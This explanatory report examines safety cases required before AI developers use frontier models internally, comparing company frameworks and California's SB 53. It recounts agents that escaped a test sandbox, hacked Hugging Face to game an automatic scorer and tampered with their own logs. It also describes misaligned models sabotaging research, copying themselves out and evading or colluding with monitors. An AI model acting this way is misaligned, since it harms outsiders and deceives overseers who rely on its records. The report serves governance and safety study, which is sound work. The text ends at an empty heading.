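# Safety cases required before a developer uses its own most capable AI models

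## What a safety case for internal use is

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and, more recently, self-driving cars. Some AI developers, researchers and officials now want them for the most capable AI models too. They want the case made before the company's own staff start using a new model for real work, which is earlier than most rules require and can be months before the public hears of the model. Under this proposal, a developer whose model can automate AI research, or act for long stretches without supervision, could not use it in daily work until the developer had argued convincingly that the risk of internal use was acceptable.

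Suppose a parent builds a treehouse and claims that three children can play on it at once, in ordinary weather, without the platform giving way. The argument is that the platform will hold if the branch and bolts can bear more than the weight of three children, and that they can. The evidence is the load rating on the packet of bolts and the fact that four adults have stood on the platform. A neighbour then points out that children jump, which strains a branch far more than standing still. Safety engineers call this a defeater, meaning a specific objection that breaks a step of the case if nobody answers it. The parent can answer it by having the four adults jump, or can narrow the claim to two children and no jumping, but citing the load rating again would not address it.

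Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into objectives (what the claim has to establish), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). They require the claim to be about an outcome. "We ran the best available tests" describes a process, so it belongs in a safety case only with an explanation of why passing those tests means that the risk is low enough. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides. A case is narrower than a safety framework, the company-wide policy for handling dangerous models, because it covers one model rather than all of them. It has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the developer kept to them.

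Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in those industries had long shown that a plant was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave nobody a reason to examine the whole system. Defence, aerospace and software firms later adopted safety cases too. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics argue that a safety case can give false assurance because an adequate one is hard to write and hard to review. For AI, much of the appeal is flexibility, since nobody yet knows enough to write design rules that would make a highly capable model safe, but that lack of knowledge also makes a safety case harder to write.

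### Internal use, and why rules about release miss it

Internal use, or internal deployment, is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or agents for practical work, whether or not the public can also use it. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks largely by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as covering systems available only inside the organisation that made them, and distinguishes it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet used for work. The broader definition suits a safety case better because a company may sell one version of a model and use another, with different limits, internally.

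The limits on a model can differ a lot between customers and staff. Customers normally get a model that refuses harmful requests, with content filters and a metered interface. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let the model read private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. A reviewer who tests the public product therefore learns fairly little about the system on the company's own servers. The illustrative case that Buhl and colleagues sketch covers a model open to anyone with a free account. A case for internal use would have to name the teams, the permissions and the safeguards that staff have switched off.

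Developers can also use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-offence abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Earlier, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public could, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover that period, and it never covers a model that the company keeps to itself. Kwon and Casper read a US federal bill introduced in September 2025 as having this gap, because its enforcement begins only when a system is released outside the company.

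Internal models are also harder for outsiders to monitor. Users, journalists and rivals notice when a released product misbehaves, and the product has versions. An internal model can change from week to week as engineers retrain it and connect it to other systems, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, Kwon and Casper point out that government inspectors work on site. The constant change is as much a problem for safety cases as for regulators, since a case describes a system at one moment. Buhl and colleagues address this with an expiry condition. Their hypothetical developer leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training, and must write a new case once the model has used up that margin.

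### The routes to harm

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a short essay from a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, describes several of the routes. The one that most worries people inside the industry is sabotage by a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Sabotage can be subtle. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a news article of July 2026, describes a model that fudges some numbers, buries an inconvenient result or steers researchers towards dead ends. Small distortions like these are hard to catch in research, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. They could also pass to the model's successors where models write a developer's code, and Anthropic has said its Claude models write over 80% of its internal code. Even without malice, a model that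 tries too hard to follow its instructions might reduce oversight because oversight gets in the way. METR adds that a misaligned agent could copy itself off the company's hardware, and that some of this could happen during training, before anyone has decided whether to use the model.

Even without misalignment, an employee with the right permissions could misuse an unrestricted model for a cyberattack or for private or ideological ends. METR doubts that society wants a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such systems. Kwon and Casper also include careless use, in which a badly written prompt leads a system with wide access to act harmfully.

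Theft does not fit easily into a safety case for internal use. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever steals them can run the model without any of the developer's filters. METR observes that a company can end the risk of misuse by ending use, but that the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Refusing to approve internal use therefore leaves most of the theft risk in place, though approving it probably adds some, since more people and agents then come into contact with the model.

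A company that uses its best model for AI research may build the next one sooner, then use that one the same way, until development outpaces its own safety work and everyone else's ability to respond. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release, because decisions made inside the company determine which systems the public gets later, and when. According to Transformer, OpenAI recently disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two ways this could end badly: a misaligned system inside the research process escapes its makers' control, or the company gains great power without anyone outside noticing. The second could happen even if everything works as the company intended, which makes the harm difficult to express as a claim about whether one model is safe.

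### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack computer systems. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it wanted to see the most the models could do, so it used models less inclined to refuse cyber tasks and left out the filters that guard its products. It ran the test in an isolated environment, but the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

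The intrusion peaked from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous agent system running an unknown model. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own and said so publicly the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already raised an alert about suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

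OpenAI's technical report describes the damage. The agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into accounts on four other online services and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and reported the matter to law enforcement. The only Hugging Face customer content the agents reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

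OpenAI at first said that the models were looking for the answers to the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined transcripts from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request and reached a different view. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. About 700 agents took part, and the effort included a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Anyone preparing a safety case should find this tampering as alarming as the break-in, since a safety case for an agent rests on records of what the agent did.

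The incident happened during testing, and no staff had assigned the agents ordinary company work. A rule requiring a safety case before internal use would not by itself have stopped the run, because developers run such tests partly to learn what a safety case would need to cover. The incident is therefore weak evidence about research sabotage or staff misuse, but strong evidence for the more basic point that an unreleased model can harm outsiders without anyone at the company intending it and, in this case, without the company knowing for a week.

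California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, so a court may examine how careful the company was. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the hack was one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has met. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the allegations remain unproven.

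### From a test before release to a case before use

The proposal to move the check forward predates the incident. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had already promised an "affirmative case" on misalignment risk for a model able to automate research work. METR gave the general reasoning in a January 2025 essay. It argued that testing before release makes sense for cars and children's toys because the buyer is the person at risk, but that powerful AI is more like dangerous pathogens, which require laboratories to take precautions long before anyone deploys anything. At a minimum, METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked them to forecast what their next models would be able to do, avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle, and publish how they make such decisions. METR still wanted developers to test models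 before release.

METR's list of tests falls short of a safety case, because a developer can run every test without saying what result would be good enough, or why. In an April 2025 report, Apollo Research likewise called for checks before internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues come closer to requiring an argument. They write that whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should produce a risk report and argue why the model is safe to deploy.

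A risk report differs from a required safety case in that nobody has to approve it before use begins. It is a developer's assessment of the risk from its models, and is normally published. It may contain as much evidence as a safety case, and a report written after months of use can also describe what actually happened. When a safety case is required, use does not start if the reviewer rejects it. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires something closer to a report, which the largest developers file privately with the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that nothing in such laws obliges a company's safety practices "to meet any minimum bar for quality". When it is unclear which kind of document a company has written, it helps to ask whether use would have gone ahead if the document had been unconvincing.

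Besides arguing that its safeguards would contain a dangerous model, a developer can make two arguments about the model itself. The inability argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause the harm, even if it tried. The evidence comes from tests in which the model falls short of danger levels the developer set beforehand, so the argument gets harder to make as models become more capable. The alignment argument is that the model could cause the harm but would not try to. This requires evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is checking, which tests may not provide if the model recognises that it is being tested.

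## What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic require before internal use

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that the company wrote and can change itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early policies from three developers, all of which planned to test models before deployment and set conditions under which they would halt if their safeguards fell short. Companies agree much less about internal use. Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the three that makes a safety case, under that name, a condition of some internal uses. OpenAI's framework calls for a similar document under another name but is unclear about when internal use requires it, though OpenAI has since announced stricter practices in blog posts. Anthropic promised something close to a safety case in 2024 and has since moved to risk reports.

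### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is based on Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Some levels concern misuse, such as for cyberattacks. Two concern machine-learning research and development, and these matter most for internal use.

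A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and a model could probably replace one team long before it could replace them all. The cost condition also excludes a model that can do all the work but at ten times the price.

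The acceleration level is also odd because it describes something that has already happened. Google cannot observe that a model has sped up its research until researchers have used the model for research, and the safety case was meant to come before that use. Google's testing schedule does not solve this problem, because the company promises a full assessment against the levels before a model's first external deployment but not before its first internal one. Otherwise, it commits only to assessing risk "as appropriate" at various checkpoints before and after deployment.

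Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. A model that crosses one might reach the level before the next full assessment, so Google then examines how close it is and prepares a response plan. For the AI research levels, Google may also use records of how fast its own research is progressing. It reasons that nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to make a model do AI research, though outsiders might try much harder to get dangerous help from one. That seems right, and the approach should work if each model speeds up research a little more than the last. It would work badly if one new model sped up research much more, because the records would describe its weaker predecessors.

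Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, required a safety case before general release but not before internal use. In September 2025, version 3.0 extended the requirement to "large scale internal deployment" of a model that had reached a research level, but had no glossary defining "large scale". Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, changed the wording to "high-risk internal deployments" and added a glossary, which defines these as releases to Google's own staff alone, for purposes that could "enable severe threat scenarios". Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

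The new phrase shifts attention from how many people use a model to what they do with it, which directs effort to the uses more likely to cause severe harm. Four engineers using a model to rewrite the system that protects Google's model weights would be a high-risk use, while ten thousand employees using it to tidy their emails probably would not, even though only the second use is large-scale. Google itself decides which uses are high-risk, with two examples to go on. This discretion matters less than it might, because staff would want a model at a research level mainly for automating research, which is one of the examples.

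Before a high-risk internal deployment of such a model, Google's teams build safeguards, which may include limits on what the model can reach, monitoring, auditing and alignment training. They test the safeguards and write a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains. The assessment may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely people will use the model, how prone the model is to misbehave, and whether similar models have caused incidents before. At a Critical Capability Level, a safety case must accompany the assessment. Google defines this as an "assessable argument" showing how it has reduced severe risks from the model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level, so the case rightly makes a claim about an outcome. The safety case has a slightly smaller role in version 3.1, where it supplements a separate assessment, than in version 3.0, where the assessment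 itself took the form of a safety case.

The deployment can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google does not name that body in version 3.1, which describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with a route for escalation. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes earlier, more specific Google wording under which internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council would approve response plans. After deployment, staff must send any material update to the safety case back to the governance function, which helps because internal models keep changing.

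Google may keep training and testing a model at either research level without a safety case, provided that it considers the security around the weights adequate. This is partly reasonable, since developers have to test a model to learn what it can do. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Google's rule would not have required a safety case for that test.

Google also requires no safety case for internal use when a model reaches one of its misuse levels, meaning it could give serious help with a biological weapon, a high-impact cyberattack or large-scale manipulation. Google would want a safety case only before releasing such a model to the public. The company reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the danger from insiders. That may be adequate for a dishonest employee, but it does not cover an agent that uses its own hacking skills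 for something nobody asked it to do. Google deals with that danger separately, through a lower threshold.

Google's Tracked Capability Levels are thresholds for risks of significant rather than severe harm. Version 3.1 introduced one for misalignment, which covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable. Google's governance function must accept the risk before high-risk internal use begins, but Google does not require a safety case.

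Google can accept the risk solely on the ground that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This alignment argument, with no safeguards behind it, needs strong evidence because a model at this level is by definition good at noticing its circumstances and may notice a test. The rule is still firmer than the one in version 3.0, where Google called its approach to misalignment exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk.

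### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, where it could create a new kind of danger. One example of a covered deployment is any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally". When it is unclear whether the Framework covers a model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

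A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself by fully automating AI research. OpenAI would recognise this from an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or from a sustained increase in its own pace of progress. For thesecond, OpenAI would have to make a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and keep up that pace for several months.

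OpenAI's requirements at these levels leave a gap over internal use. At High, the self-improvement entry in its table of thresholds requires only strong security controls, which guard against theft and intrusion. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. So if every researcher had the equivalent of a capable engineer as an assistant, this entry would require the company to protect the model's weights but not to argue that using the model internally was safe. OpenAI explains that High is an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require. The Framework also has a general rule that every covered system at High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and on a broad reading that rule includes internal agents. Anyone checking OpenAI's compliance would have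 to decide whether to apply the table or the general rule.

Where OpenAI does need safeguards, its staff describe them in a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk and note the limits of their information. A separate Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. A board committee oversees the process.

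A Safeguards Report comes close to a safety case, and OpenAI even supplies claims that one could rest on. It keeps claims about malicious users apart from claims about a misaligned model, of which there are five:

- Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out tasks by itself, including harmful ones.
- Value alignment: the model avoids harm in new situations without instructions and has shown minimal signs of behaviour such as deception or scheming.
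- Instruction alignment: the model reliably follows instructions, even vague ones, and the instructions rule out the routes to severe harm.
- Reliable and robust system oversight: human and AI overseers would detect harmful actions, or attempts to subvert the safeguards, and prevent them.
- System architecture: the model lacks the permissions and channels it would need to cause harm.

Lack of autonomous capability is an inability argument, the two kinds of alignment make an alignment argument, and oversight and architecture are ways of containing a model that might be dangerous. Not all of these suit a model that does research inside the company. Staff want an agent that works alone for hours, so claiming that it cannot act autonomously would contradict the reason for using it. Tight permissions also make the agent less useful, since one that cannot launch an experiment saves a researcher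 little time. The safety case therefore has to rest mostly on alignment and oversight. OpenAI rightly makes the oversight claim harder to establish by asking that the case for a High or Critical model hold up against any ability or tendency the model has shown to undermine its safeguards, for instance by colluding with the AI systems that monitor it.

OpenAI expects that most deployments will reuse safeguards from earlier ones and need little new testing. It can also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. Google allows a similar comparison with other companies' models when it assesses misuse, but does not list it as a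 factor for the research levels. Google's approach suits internal use better, because another developer's weak safeguards do not make sabotage inside one's own company less harmful.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One entry in OpenAI's table requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI reasons that a model able to hack and to pursue a long series of actions without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to deal with every other risk.

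In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own rule by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the rule's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, and that it did not believe the model had such autonomy.

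The text supports both readings. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column that describes the risk, and the safeguards make sense as a response to that risk. But the column that sets out the safeguards has no such condition, so someone who looked there for OpenAI's commitment would find an unconditional requirement. A rule is weak if a company can satisfy it by applying a condition from the next column, even in good faith.

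OpenAI's reading also makes the duty depend on long-range autonomy, which the company has no fixed way of measuring. OpenAI calls it a Research Category, a capability that it studies but does not yet track with formal thresholds. Under the Framework, the suggested response to a model that has this capability and is also High or Critical in any tracked category is a Safeguards Report on misalignment. The accusation therefore depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough, and the Framework sets no level for deciding that. Google's policy would not have required a safety case for the model's internal use, since Google's cyber level does not trigger one, so on the critics' reading OpenAI had made the stricter promise.

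### Critical capability and the promised rewrite

OpenAI had no model at Critical when it wrote the Framework, and it expected to update the text before it had one, but a model reached that level first. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did.

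The Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped part of its work, pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, and in mid-August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It announced the new safeguards, which included stronger isolation, in blog posts. The important one for internal use was a requirement to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, not only in training and tests. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

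In the August post OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. No new version appeared in the weeks after the Astra decision. Between 7 October and 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists the company's announcements, included only a revised statement of how its models should behave and several posts on monitoring. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. That document applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight, and OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. OpenAI's rules for internal use are therefore spread across the 2025 Preparedness Framework and a series of later posts.

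### OpenAI's safety cases for training and its three stages

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings surprises that make it hard to match the rigour of cases for aircraft or nuclear power. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

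OpenAI's procedure is more demanding than the word "aspirational" suggests. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A person from another team then writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI makes this part of performance reviews. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

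These terms are stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and the leadership can overrule it. The dissent report is in effect an organised search for defeaters, which neither the Preparedness Framework nor Google's policy requires. Its value will depend on how free the dissenter feels to criticise a colleague's project. However, the guidelines are narrower than the Framework. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI was still putting them into effect when it published them.

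OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the scheme to internal deployment. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the model stays in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Once staff begin to use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

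Internal deployment changes the risk a good deal because employees can then give the model access to more of the internet, to Slack, to code repositories and to internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that point OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment, system-level protection and live monitoring. It watches especially for a model that gets round security restrictions or sends sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

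A developer cannot simply reuse its safety case for training when it moves to internal deployment. If the training case argued that the model could do little damage because its sandbox had no live internet connection, that argument no longer holds once an engineer connects the model to the company's code and messages. Evidence about the model's alignment might still count, although staff will ask the model to do things it never met in training. A reviewer should expect a new argument at the safety review before internal deployment, and should be wary of a training case that has only been relabelled.

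OpenAI has also built a technical barrier that makes one of these requirements a condition of running a model. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that tracks AI work across its research computers and can stop it. The Russian-language news site The Insider describes the system in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get clearance from Control Room before producing an answer. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI can halt a job within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, every request is blocked until it recovers.

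The rule covers jobs such as training experiments, data processing and tests (which Google exempts), so it applies to much of what an agent would do in AI research. An engineer's everyday coding session with an agent is less clearly a research job, yet much of the risk of sabotage comes from these sessions, because they are where a model's code enters the company's systems. Someone preparing a case at OpenAI would need to establish whether a proposed use counts as a research job before deciding what to write.

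On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI described their first assessments, of models in training and internal use, as "complementing our safety cases". The phrase suggests that OpenAI now regards its safety cases as working documents, which it had not quite done in September.

OpenAI's leaders want the check to happen even earlier. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a 30 November blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. They proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A check at that point would answer the objection that a misaligned model could do harm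 during training. For now it is a proposal for common industry standards, and OpenAI wants rivals to adopt it too because its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Anthropic

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one research-automation threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic committed to developing an affirmative case for any model that reached it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which quotes the provision, the case had to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how Anthropic had mitigated them to acceptable levels.

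This requirement amounted to a safety case, though it was not called one, because Anthropic had to argue for an outcome. It covered the risk from a model's own misaligned goals, but not misuse by employees. It depended on a model's capabilities, not on public release, so a model that never left the company could trigger it. Anthropic also did not have to decide which internal uses were large-scale or high-risk, a question on which Google changed its position within seven months.

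The provision was weaker on approval, because Anthropic promised to develop a case but did not promise that staff would wait to use the model until somebody had accepted it. The 2025 comparison says that high-risk cases are escalated to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the board's members. Escalation can put a case before people with the authority to stop a deployment, but it does not necessarily mean that staff must wait for their decision before using the model.

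Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this arrangement with risk reports and a published roadmap of planned safety work. A risk report needs no approval before use begins, though Anthropic may well reason as carefully as before. For a model such as Mythos Preview, which staff had for weeks before the public heard of it, the date of the assessment matters as much as its quality. If the assessment arrives in the fifth week, Anthropic can still restrict the model, but it is too late to prevent a change the model made to the company's code in the first week.

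### Meta, xAI and a comparison

Neither Meta nor xAI had a comparable rule in its 2025 framework. Meta's covered chemical, biological and cyber threats but had no threshold for research automation. For a high-risk model, Meta committed to withholding release and limiting access to a core research team. This reduces the number of internal users but doesn't require an argument that their use is safe. xAI's framework covered loss of control over a model but relied on benchmark scores to assess that risk.

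The table compares the provisions of the three companies that have gone further. OpenAI has two rows because the practices it announced in late 2026 are not part of the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has two because its earlier and later policies are of different kinds.

| Policy | Trigger | Document | Who approves | Internal uses covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Either machine-learning research level | Residual risk assessment with a safety case | An unnamed internal governance function | High-risk uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure | Further development; lower-risk staff use; models that reach only a misuse level. The stealth level requires an assessment but no safety case |
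| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High or Critical capability in a tracked category | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Significant internal agents; large-scale internal deployment at High for cybersecurity | The entry for High self-improvement calls only for security controls; OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival has weaker ones |
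| OpenAI, practices announced September to November 2026 | A frontier reinforcement-learning run; an agentic research job; a move to the next of three stages | Safety case for training runs and agentic jobs; safety review between stages | For training runs, senior leaders, each with a veto | Agentic research jobs, and internal deployment through the safety review | The training guidelines do not cover deployment |
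| Anthropic, policy from October 2024 | Ability to automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | Affirmative case on misalignment | Escalation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases | Not limited to particular uses | Misuse by staff falls outside the affirmative case |
| Anthropic, from version 3.0 (February 2026) | No case required before use | Risk report | No approval needed before use | Not a condition of internal use | Not applicable |

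## What the law requires for internal use

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their own frameworks, so it matters whether any law requires them to justify internal use before it begins. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed relevant laws, but none requires a developer to get outside approval before its staff start using a new model. The three state laws require developers to assess the risk from internal use and report on it. The EU comes closer to requiring a justification in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether its rules cover a model used only internally.

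### California

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties fall on any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The definition includes risk from the developer's own "use" of a model. It fits a break-in better than research sabotage, since a model that quietly corrupts its successors over many months may never cause one identifiable incident.

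Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Two of the framework's required topics concern internal use. One is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The other is how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

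That second topic is the closest California comes to requiring a check before use, but it falls well short. The company designs the review itself, and Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. Kwon and Casper add that nobody has defined "extensively", which could refer to how long the model is used, how much it is used or how far the company relies on the results. A developer could let forty researchers use a model as a coding agent for a month and classify this as a trial rather than extensive use.

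SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own published framework, so a company that breaks its framework also breaks the law. If Google relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to satisfy SB 53, its promise of a safety case before high-risk internal deployment is enforceable in California, although the law itself does not require one. Google could still withdraw the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, and a court might have to decide which one the law binds it to. The compliance requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million as the bill went through, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The lower amount is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company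 large enough to face these duties.

The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to publish these assessments, so the summaries are confidential. Kwon and Casper object that the state receives no underlying data and has no independent way to check the summaries. If staff start using a model the day after a summary goes in, the state may hear nothing about it for nearly three months. The public report on each new model doesn't prevent this delay, because it is due only when a company deploys the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party.

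Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. It is unclear whether an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. Most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which occurred. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents tampered with logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so there is an argument for reporting the incident, though a company could argue against it.

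### New York and Illinois

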